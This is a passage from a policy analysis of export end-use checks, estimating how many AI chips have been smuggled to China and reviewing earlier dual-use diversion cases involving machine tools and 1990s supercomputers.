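BIS replied to the Russia audit that comparing checks with all American exports was misleading, because most exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. It also argued that the auditors had ignored its resources. During the two years, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed in 10 places abroad, plus two US-based agents who traveled to countries the officers did not cover.

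BIS added that almost 20% of the checks had results that were not favorable, which in its view showed that the checks were effective. This figure includes 38 unfavorable ratings and 94 unverified ones, so about 70% of these results came from checks that officers could not complete. Finding a locked office is useful to an officer but doesn't confirm a violation. BIS also can't tell from a high rate of bad results how many diverters its officers missed. The auditors noted that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improved compliance.

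The auditors and BIS disagreed most sharply about how many checks are enough. The auditors wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush their visits to meet it. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, and that a shortage of officers makes it more important to send them to the riskiest buyers.

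BIS is right that a quota could encourage officers to choose quick, easy visits. An officer could check 20 small machine shops in the time it takes to go through one large data center. But BIS could avoid this by basing its target on the value or sensitivity of the goods it checks. Without an estimate of how many checks BIS needs, Congress can't tell whether 1,840 a year is nearly enough or far too few.

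### How many officers do the visits

According to GAO, BIS increased its checks from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. It did 1,840 in fiscal year 2025, about 88% of them by officers stationed abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that there were 12 of these officers. If there were 12 throughout the year, they averaged about 135 checks each, or more than two a week.

That leaves little time to inspect a building that holds thousands of servers. Export control officers also often cover several countries each, and dozens of countries have no officer, according to the text of a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

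The number of officers abroad should rise. Kessler told lawmakers that his budget request for fiscal year 2026 would pay for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Congress has since provided money to hire more. A year later, BIS requested enough for fiscal year 2027 to go from 25 officers to more than 65, according to Mondaq's commentary *More Guards, No Guides*. It is unclear whether the 25 included vacant posts. The 2027 request would nearly double BIS's total budget, from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

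In February 2026, Peters told Congress that despite the new money, "our resources are spread thin." BIS may also have been losing staff. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a loss of roughly 20% of employees across the Commerce Department and asked how many had left BIS.

More officers would help, but it is hard to work out how many BIS needs. GAO found that BIS had not done a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. BIS counts its checks, but the figures it gave GAO do not include how long the checks take.

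### Blue Lantern checks on arms exports

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other defense goods, and checks some of the buyers through a program called Blue Lantern. Of more than 350 cases that the program closed in fiscal year 2025, 27% were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports 123 of 341, or 36%, for the year before. Over the two years, nearly a third of cases closed unfavorably, compared with 6% of BIS's Russia-related checks.

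The two agencies use "unfavorable" differently, so the fivefold difference in their rates does not mean that arms buyers are five times as likely to lie. The most common reason for an unfavorable Blue Lantern finding is that the foreign party refused to cooperate, as happened in 55 cases in 2025. BIS would normally rate such a case "unverified." Adding BIS's unverified ratings to its unfavorable ones raises its rate from 6% to almost 20%, which closes about half the gap.

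The State Department also fails companies for problems that have little to do with diversion. In 2024 these included 22 cases with an unlicensed party and 11 where the buyer lacked secure storage. In an older review of exports to China, the State Department Office of Inspector General explained that a finding could be unfavorable because the license application contained "derogatory, incomplete, or inaccurate information." An applicant who left out a shipping company by mistake could therefore get the same unfavorable finding as one who invented a buyer.

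"Derogatory information" about a foreign party was a factor in 29 cases in 2025. The Export Law Blog complained that this can mean a source has privately told investigators something damaging, which is enough to end a license application. Such a tip may be correct, but it is different from an officer's finding, on a site visit, that the goods are gone.

The Blue Lantern category closest to diversion is unauthorized reexport or retransfer, in which the buyer passes the goods on without permission. It was a leading cause in four of the 341 cases in 2024, about 1%. The true number may be higher, because a buyer who has sold the goods has a reason to refuse a visit.

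Neither agency picks its checks at random. The State Department stresses that it chooses the transactions most at risk of diversion or misuse, according to Jensen's legal commentary on the program, so its unfavorable rate depends on how selective it is. In 2012 it started 820 checks and 20% of results were unfavorable, according to the Export Law Blog. In 2024 it started only 292, and 36% of the cases it closed were unfavorable. The rate may have risen because staff keep the most suspicious cases when they can do fewer checks. In 2025 the number of new checks rose to more than 390 and the unfavorable rate fell. That fits this explanation, but the lower rate could also reflect better behavior by buyers.

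Rates for individual regions vary even more. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable rate rose from 16.7% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The region accounted for only about 4% of the checks started in 2025, or roughly 16, so a few cases could have caused most of the change.

### What the ratings reveal about certificates

If all 544 favorable ratings were correct, the Russia-related results give a rough range of 5.6% to 19.5% for the share of checked buyers that had broken the rules. The low end applies if the 94 unverified buyers were all honest companies that had moved or didn't want visitors, and the high end applies if they had all diverted their goods. BIS could narrow the range by following up on the unverified buyers, but the audit suggests that it often did not.

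Some favorable ratings may be wrong too. If, for illustration, one in 20 of the buyers rated favorably had deceived the officer, there would be 27 more violators, and the range would become about 10% to 24%. The alleged preparations for the Super Micro visit are a reason to think some buyers do deceive officers, but they involved an unusually large and well-organized scheme. A small trading company that has resold its only server would probably find it harder to fool an officer.

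An unfavorable rating doesn't prove that the end-use statement was false when the buyer signed it. The buyer might have signed in good faith and then sold the goods a year later when money ran short, or broken a license condition that had nothing to do with who was using them. A favorable rating describes only the day of the visit, since a server found in the right place can be shipped elsewhere a month later.

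It is even harder to draw conclusions about buyers whom BIS did not check. If the buyers that specialists chose to check were five times as likely as the average buyer to have broken the rules, a 5.6% violation rate among them would mean a rate of about 1.1% among buyers in general. If the specialists' choices were no better than chance, the general rate would also be 5.6%. The auditors' findings about how specialists chose their targets make it difficult to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

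The checks could also miss the worst buyers. BIS depends on foreign governments for access, so its officers may have the most trouble getting into places where diversion is most common. A smuggler who names an American end user, as Hsu did for his first order, also gives BIS no foreign buyer to visit. To estimate how many certificates are false, BIS would need to choose at least some buyers at random and visit them with little warning.

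The checks reveal more about individual buyers than about buyers in general. The May audit describes a company that did not respond to BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, which the paperwork gave as the location of the goods' final recipient. This is strong evidence that the paperwork was wrong. The officer recommended putting the company on the Unverified List, but the specialist never nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

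BIS added no parties from the 29 unverified cases in 2022 to its Unverified List, and it added parties from only eight of the 65 cases in 2023. Listing is not automatic, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 of the remaining cases. Sellers can search the Unverified List but not BIS's internal watch list. A server maker that looked up one of the unlisted buyers there would have found no sign of the failed check, and could have accepted the buyer's next end-use statement in good faith.

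## Estimates of how many chips are diverted

BIS's ratings and the criminal cases leave out buyers that BIS did not choose to visit and smugglers who were not caught. To work out how often end-use statements fail, an analyst also needs to know how many chips reached China despite the controls and how many chips companies sold abroad. Neither total is public, so researchers have used court papers, news reports, trade data and online listings to try to estimate how many chips reached China.

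Many of these estimates use the H100-equivalent as a unit, because newer chips do far more work than older ones. Analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

### The 2025 estimate

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave an early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an older study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had found smuggling only "to a limited extent" but warned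 that it might grow.

Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large volumes from server makers and re-export some of them. Their Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values for uncertain inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, to produce a range of possible totals for diverted chips.

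CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can advertise the same servers, and a seller may exaggerate to attract customers. The listings also exclude chips already sold or ordered privately.

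Resale prices are even harder to turn into a count, because both crackdowns and growing demand can raise them. Analysts mainly use prices to convert the value of reported sales into a number of chips, so assuming half the true price doubles the estimate.

### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

The most detailed estimate so far is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the total diverted through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

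The first calculation starts with 12 alleged cases, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. A rough version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Count three-quarters of the chips in the Super Micro allegations (106,000 H100-equivalents), half of the chips said to be missing from Megaspeed (55,000) and all the chips in the other cases (30,000). The total is 191,000.
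2. Multiply by 0.8, because Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. This leaves 153,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate. At Epoch AI's median of 25%, the total is about 610,000.

Epoch AI's own simulation produces a median of 530,000. The detection rate matters most, and it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which would put the rough total between 1.5 million and 190,000 respectively. Epoch AI bases its median partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop because catching one smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. This approach is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

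The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that end users obtained without a broker, which it estimates at roughly a fifth of the total. These end users are harder for journalists to find than brokers, who advertise to attract customers. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

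Epoch AI compares its results with estimates by CNAS and by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI dates Zakaria's work to April 2025, but April 2026 seems more likely, since the CNAS report came out in June 2025. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Estimate | Year covered | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
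| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on the CNAS method. Epoch AI also uses five of the same cases on both sides of its estimate. It averages the two sides, which gives a narrower range than either side alone because an error on one side often offsets an error on the other. If both sides rely on the same mistaken news report, the errors won't cancel, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

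Newer allegations could raise the total. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, November 2026) relays a report by The Information that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The Information relied on two people who know her, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the claim is true, this one network moved more chips than all 12 cases on Epoch AI's list combined, though its shipments may overlap with those cases. It would also mean that either the total is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate or far more than a quarter of the smuggling has now come to light.

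### Trade records and data-center capacity

Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on smugglers or journalists. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, both countries should record it. Juniewicz compared their records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer probably has less reason than the exporter to hide them from customs.

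At about $31,000 per chip, the average in Epoch AI's Super Micro figures, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips. But some of the gap may be ordinary servers, and two countries can record the same trade differently even when both report accurately. *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that trade through Hong Kong has traditionally pushed American import figures above China's export figures. Malaysia might likewise record a server as an export to Hong Kong while China records it as an import from Malaysia. The comparison also misses servers that are smuggled through other countries or that the importer declares as something else.

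Searches of individual records produce much smaller numbers. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months (C4ADS, 2026). It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents.

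Another method is to compare a country's chip imports with its data-center capacity. Grunewald applies this to the Bangkok company that reportedly bought the servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This is good evidence that many of the servers went elsewhere, but it doesn't show where. The method can also lead analysts to count servers waiting in a warehouse as smuggled.

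Diversion through Malaysia is harder to estimate because the country is building data centers quickly. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* noted that such a jump could come from either a growing cloud industry or more smuggling.

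Counting the computing capacity installed in China doesn't reliably show how many chips are diverted. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI computing systems as a lower bound because they include only verified systems, and a company with smuggled servers has an obvious reason to keep its system out of the data.

### The computing power Chinese developers use

Analysts can also work backward from AI models. For example, if a developer trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, on chips that each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, it would have needed about 3,200 chips. If it had bought only 1,000 legally, analysts would need to explain where the other 2,200 came from.

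The developer may have acted legally, by renting chips abroad or using ones it bought before the controls. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, says that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained leading models on American chips it had obtained legally because the restrictions came late. Developers also often don't disclose how much computing power they used.

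Evidence about the type of chip has the same weakness. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. A month earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Israeli security firm identified 32 B300 chips on China Telecom's network but could not tell where they physically were.

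### From a total to a failure rate

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents can imply a failure rate of 3% or 33%, depending on which sales an analyst divides it by.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s were sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. This is the largest possible denominator for a failure rate, but it includes chips that stayed in the United States and needed no export paperwork. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which leaves about 5.6 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. That figure still includes Chinese-made chips and legal sales to China, so the failure rate for other exports is probably somewhat higher than a rate calculated from it.

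The denominator for the likely transit countries requires more guesswork. According to Notebookcheck, Malaysia's imports in the first four months of 2025 were 32% above the total for all of 2024, which implies about $4.9 billion for 2024. If the early 2025 pace lasted all year, imports for the two years would total about $24 billion. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro figures, that is roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If Singapore, Thailand and other transit countries together imported half as much as Malaysia, the total for all of them would be about 2 million.

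| Chips in the denominator | H100-equivalents | Share diverted (low estimate) | Share diverted (median) | Share diverted (high estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sold worldwide | 20 million | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |
| All outside the United States | 5.6 million | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Likely transit countries | 2 million | 15% | 33% | 80% |

The last row assumes that every diverted chip passed through these countries. If a quarter took other routes, the median would fall to about 25%. The Malaysian trade gap suggests a lower rate for that country, since $3.2 billion is about 13% of $24 billion, but it excludes servers that traveled through a third country. Even a 13% rate would give a seller much more reason to worry about an order from Malaysia than the worldwide figure of 3%.

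These figures don't measure the share of certificates that are false, because one certificate can cover thousands of chips. If 990 honest buyers order 100 chips each and 10 smugglers order 3,300 each, smugglers get 25% of the chips but sign only 1% of the certificates. The real market may be similar, since the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, although large schemes are also more likely to attract attention. If smuggling is concentrated in a few large orders, a government could prevent much of the loss by checking the biggest orders from little-known buyers, even if it had to accept most other certificates without a visit.

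### Disagreements about scale

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That arguably describes smuggled chips' 3% share of worldwide sales, but not their one-third share of China's computing power, which the controls exist to limit.

Nvidia also says it eventually found Megaspeed's missing chips. If none of them went to China, the rough total above would fall from 610,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000, which is still large.

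Others argue that smuggling matters less than the chips China can buy or rent legally. CNAS estimated that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 900,000 H200s, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so legal sales could exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. So far they have been much lower. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval.

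The case that rented access rivals smuggling is stronger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent commercially. Chinese customers would need to rent only about 7% of them to match Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. These comparisons matter for deciding which controls to tighten, but they don't make end-use statements any more reliable.

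Congress has not obtained a total for diverted chips either. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the most important aim of the December hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and that Jensen Huang "could not, or would not" say. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data center.

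They will also need records from the transit countries, which may not exist. On December 1, 2026, CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reported that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the country's chip customers.

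## Earlier dual-use cases: machine tools and supercomputers, 1980s to 2004

The United States and its allies relied on companies' statements to control dual-use goods long before AI chips existed. It may be years before anyone knows how many AI chips smugglers have diverted, but courts and auditors have already examined several of the earlier cases in detail. Those cases involve machine tools, which cut metal parts for aircraft and submarines, and the high-performance computers of the 1990s, the closest precedent for AI servers.

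### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In April 1981 the Soviet Union ordered four machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, for milling ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* describes each as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes. The machines could cut along nine axes, or directions of movement, at once, which made the propellers smoother and therefore quieter. COCOM, the committee through which Western countries and Japan coordinated export controls, banned sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc.

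Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, which COCOM's rules allowed, to a civilian electric-power project in Leningrad. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that company officials later admitted falsifying documents to make five- and nine-axis machines look like two-axis ones.

The company also altered the machines to match the paperwork. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg downgraded them before shipment, and Kongsberg employees restored their full capabilities in Leningrad. An official inspecting the machines at the dock might therefore have found nothing wrong. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller milling machines, worth $10.7 million, as "drilling machines," and the ministry approved them without question.

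Two of the large machines were in place by December 1983. The scheme stayed hidden for another two years, until a former employee of Wako Koeki, one of the trading companies in the deal, wrote to COCOM. As in several of the AI chip cases, the authorities learned of the fraud from a tip rather than from the export papers.

By the time of the prosecution, the legal time limit for charging the machine exports had passed, according to Timewell's *Export control violation case studies* (2026). Prosecutors could still charge the defendants over related goods, and the judgment of the Tokyo District Court (1988) includes a count for exporting cutter heads for the nine-axis machine without a licence. Japan and Norway accepted that their penalties had been too weak and tightened their licensing and enforcement. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company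 for three years.

### Machine tools for a factory that did not exist

The seller lied in the Toshiba case, but it was the buyer that broke its word in a 1994 sale to China by the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The company was closing a plant in Ohio and sold machine tools worth about $5 million to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought equipment for both military and civilian aviation. Nineteen of the tools needed licenses. They had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile, but CATIC was supposed to use them for a joint project to build 40 airliners in China.

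In 1996, GAO (the General Accounting Office until 2004) investigated the sale and found that US officials had recognized the risk of diversion and argued about it for months. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the tools could produce more than the airliners required. The declared end user, the CATIC Machining Center, did not exist yet, so the Commerce Department did not do a pre-license check. McDonnell Douglas assured the Defense Department in August 1994 that it had a "firm binding contract" for 40 aircraft, although in May it had agreed in principle to change the contract. The partners later cut the number to be built in China to 20.

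Commerce approved the licenses with 14 conditions. One was a written assurance from CATIC that it would use the tools only for the stated purpose. US embassy officials obtained the assurance on September 13, 1994, and reported it in a cable, adding that CATIC had not decided where to build the center. Commerce issued the licenses the next day.

Another condition required McDonnell Douglas to keep track of the tools. When its staff took an inventory in March 1995, about five weeks after the last shipment, they found six of the tools at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. The factory had put up a building designed for the largest, a hydraulic press. The rest were at two sites near Beijing, although the licenses required CATIC to store all the tools in one place. US embassy officials could not visit Nanchang because China objected to post-shipment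 checks.

The company reported the diversion within two weeks, but the government responded slowly. Commerce took six weeks after the report to suspend the licenses for four tools that had not yet shipped. Its enforcement office did not open an investigation until November 1995, after the Defense Department asked for one. The investigation concluded that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" US rules, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*. The last parts of the press reached an approved factory in Shanghai in August 1996, about 17 months after the discovery.

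CATIC's signed assurance did not keep the tools out of Nanchang, but a senior Commerce official told GAO that it gave the United States leverage to insist on their removal. CATIC moved them before the factory could use them. The diversion was exposed by a condition requiring the seller, McDonnell Douglas, to check on the tools in person. McDonnell Douglas could do this because it had staff in China and was a partner in a program worth about $1 billion, which CATIC also wanted to keep. A server maker selling through a distributor usually has much less influence over the final buyer.

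The case also raised a problem that applies to computers. Some of the tools had to have meters that recorded how long they ran, but officials pointed out that the meters could not show what the tools had made.

### When exporters decided who was civilian

Until 1996, American companies needed a government license to sell most high-performance computers to China or Russia. The government measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which served much the same purpose as total processing performance (TPP) does for AI chips today. Under rules that took effect in January 1996, sales to 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or weapons-related, but only above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian.

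Between the two limits, exporters decided for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. They had to keep records of their sales but didn't have to ask the government first. GAO told the Senate in 1998 that this shifted some of the work of screening buyers from the government to the computer industry, and that civilian and military buyers in China could be very hard to tell apart. License applications for these computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, Chinese buyers acquired 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS, all without individual licenses.

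Commerce had reasons for relaxing the rules. A Stanford University study for the government had concluded that machines below 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too widely available to control. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, argued that ordinary computers could match supercomputers when linked together (Odessey, 1997, *U.S. Supercomputer Sale to Russia Raises Alarm in Congress*). But GAO found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its conclusion. American manufacturers and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and foreign suppliers offered few alternatives.

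### Computers for Russian weapons laboratories

The new rules failed within a year. In the fall of 1995, two American manufacturers had applied for licenses to sell computers to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports cited by GAO in 1997 identified the companies as Convex and IBM and gave the declared use as pollution monitoring. The US government asked for more information and eventually returned the applications without approval, blocking the sales.

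In September 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers, worth $650,000, to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without a license. In a February 1997 statement, the company said it had shipped them "on the understanding that they would be used for environmental research." Russian officials then said the computers would help maintain the country's nuclear weapons.

A little research would have raised doubts about the environmental explanation, since the Arms Control Association describes Chelyabinsk-70 as one of Russia's most prominent nuclear weapons laboratories. Because of who the buyer was, any machine above 2,000 MTOPS also required a license, whatever its intended use. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also paid $182,000 in civil penalties, which also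 covered some other exports.

IBM's Russian subsidiary sold 17 computers to the Arzamas-16 laboratory through Russian firms acting as the laboratory's agents. Prosecutors said the subsidiary already knew about the laboratory's work on nuclear explosives when it began negotiating in early 1995. The subsidiary pleaded guilty. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) announced the criminal fine and a civil penalty of $171,000, which together came to about four times the $2.1 million in revenue from the sales. The civil penalty, the maximum under the charges, was only 8% of that revenue.

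### "City electricity" in Changsha

A third case closely resembles the schemes prosecutors now allege involving AI chips. In February 1997 Sun Microsystems exported a server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. At that speed, the sale needed a license only if the buyer was military or weapons-related. China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale* reports that Sun shipped the server to Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller, and that US investigators found it at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in China.

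The Changsha institute is also known as the National University of Defense Technology, which was behind the alias in the Cadence case of 2025. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), renamed BIS that year, charged one of Sun's Hong Kong subsidiaries, alleging that it and others had concealed the buyer's identity. In March 1997, during the bureau's investigation, the subsidiary allegedly caused someone to submit a statement naming the end user as "China Scientific Inst." and the end use as "city electricity." The name was too vague to look up, and the real user was the military institute.

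The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) also charged Automated Systems, alleging that the reseller knew or had reason to know who the user was. Every company between Sun and the institute could therefore have noticed the problem, but the bureau alleged that they helped to hide it.

The parent company settled in December 2003, almost seven years after the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) lists 24 charges, including an unlicensed export to the Egyptian army and breaches of the conditions on eight licenses. BIS also charged that Sun had altered an end-user certificate and submitted the false version in response to a subpoena. If so, the certificate was not even a reliable record of what the buyer had said.

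Sun and its two Hong Kong subsidiaries paid $291,000 in total, including $11,000 from each subsidiary. Automated Systems paid $22,000. The Hong Kong companies neither admitted nor denied the charges. The maximum civil penalty was then $11,000 per violation (today's flat limit is about 34 times as high), so the fines were probably too small to deter a large computer company. A criminal case, like the one against IBM's subsidiary, was a greater threat to the seller.

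### Advance notice and mandatory visits

In November 1997, Congress responded to the sales to Russia and China by passing a law that required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of the 50 countries. Four other agencies, including the Defense Department and the government's arms control agency, had 10 days to review each notice. If any agency objected in writing, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to visit each of these computers after delivery, whether or not the export had needed a license.

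The notices provide rare data on how often exporters and the government disagreed about buyers. GAO examined 938 notices filed between February 1998 and March 1999, nearly all for buyers that the exporters believed to be civilian. The agencies objected to 101, or about 11%. Of the license applications that followed, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action, which also blocked the exports.

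An objection didn't prove that the exporter was wrong. The agencies objected to 21 sales to India, mainly because of sanctions after its nuclear tests in May 1998. Excluding India, the objection rate was 80 in 899, or about 9%. Many of those objections were based on suspicion, including 29 about Chinese telecommunications companies that officials thought were close to the military. But exporters knew that the government would see these notices, so they may have dropped their most doubtful sales before filing. The rate could have been higher under the 1996 rules, when nobody was checking.

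Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received American computers without a license. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the number was small but thought it showed that the notices were working. Commerce raised only three of the objections, while the arms control agency raised 59 and Defense 55, some of them about the same sales. Exporters normally dealt with Commerce rather than the agencies that knew most about foreign militaries, which suggests that even a careful seller could have missed much of what those agencies knew.

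The mandatory visits went less well. The table covers computers exported in the first year of the law.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| All others | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China refused all visits to computers shipped before its June 1998 arrangement with Commerce. Another 82 computers arrived after that date without the Chinese government certificate the arrangement called for, because Commerce did not yet require exporters to get one. Even when China allowed a visit, its trade ministry conducted the check while an American official watched, according to a Commerce official quoted by a House select committee in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*.

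Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable. That total excluded a check in which officers found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military buyer. Commerce counted that check as incomplete because it was still investigating. A reader who saw only the completed checks would have concluded that buyers' statements were always true.

### What inspectors could and could not tell

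Inspectors could often find a computer, but it was much harder to tell what its owner used it for. Commerce instructed them to record the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and note whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. But a computer could run a weather model during the visit and a weapons simulation that night. GAO told the Senate in 1998 that visits verified a computer's location but not its use.

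In a 2004 report, GAO found similar weaknesses in checks on other dual-use goods. From fiscal year 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern, such as China, India and Russia, and completed post-shipment checks on 428, or about 6%. BIS's recent rate in China is somewhat lower, at roughly 3.6 checks for every 100 approvals.

Nearly all the licenses (99%) carried conditions on who could use the goods or how. GAO could not say how many buyers broke them, because inspectors frequently did not check. Of 25 companies GAO visited or spoke to in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, nine said US officials had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify compliance. Only five had a copy of the conditions. One Indian company produced its sales contract instead, because it thought "conditions" meant the terms of payment. Exporters had to tell buyers about the conditions,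 but not in writing, so a buyer could break conditions the exporter had accepted without knowing about them.

Agents gave favorable ratings in 82% of the checks, but they gave 62 of those ratings, more than one in six, without seeing the goods. At a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras, all but one of the cameras were away at demonstrations, and the agents accepted the company's account of where they were and how it used them. In 104 cases the agents visited only the importer, not the end user, and still rated 57 favorable. In these cases, the checks relied largely on unsupported statements.

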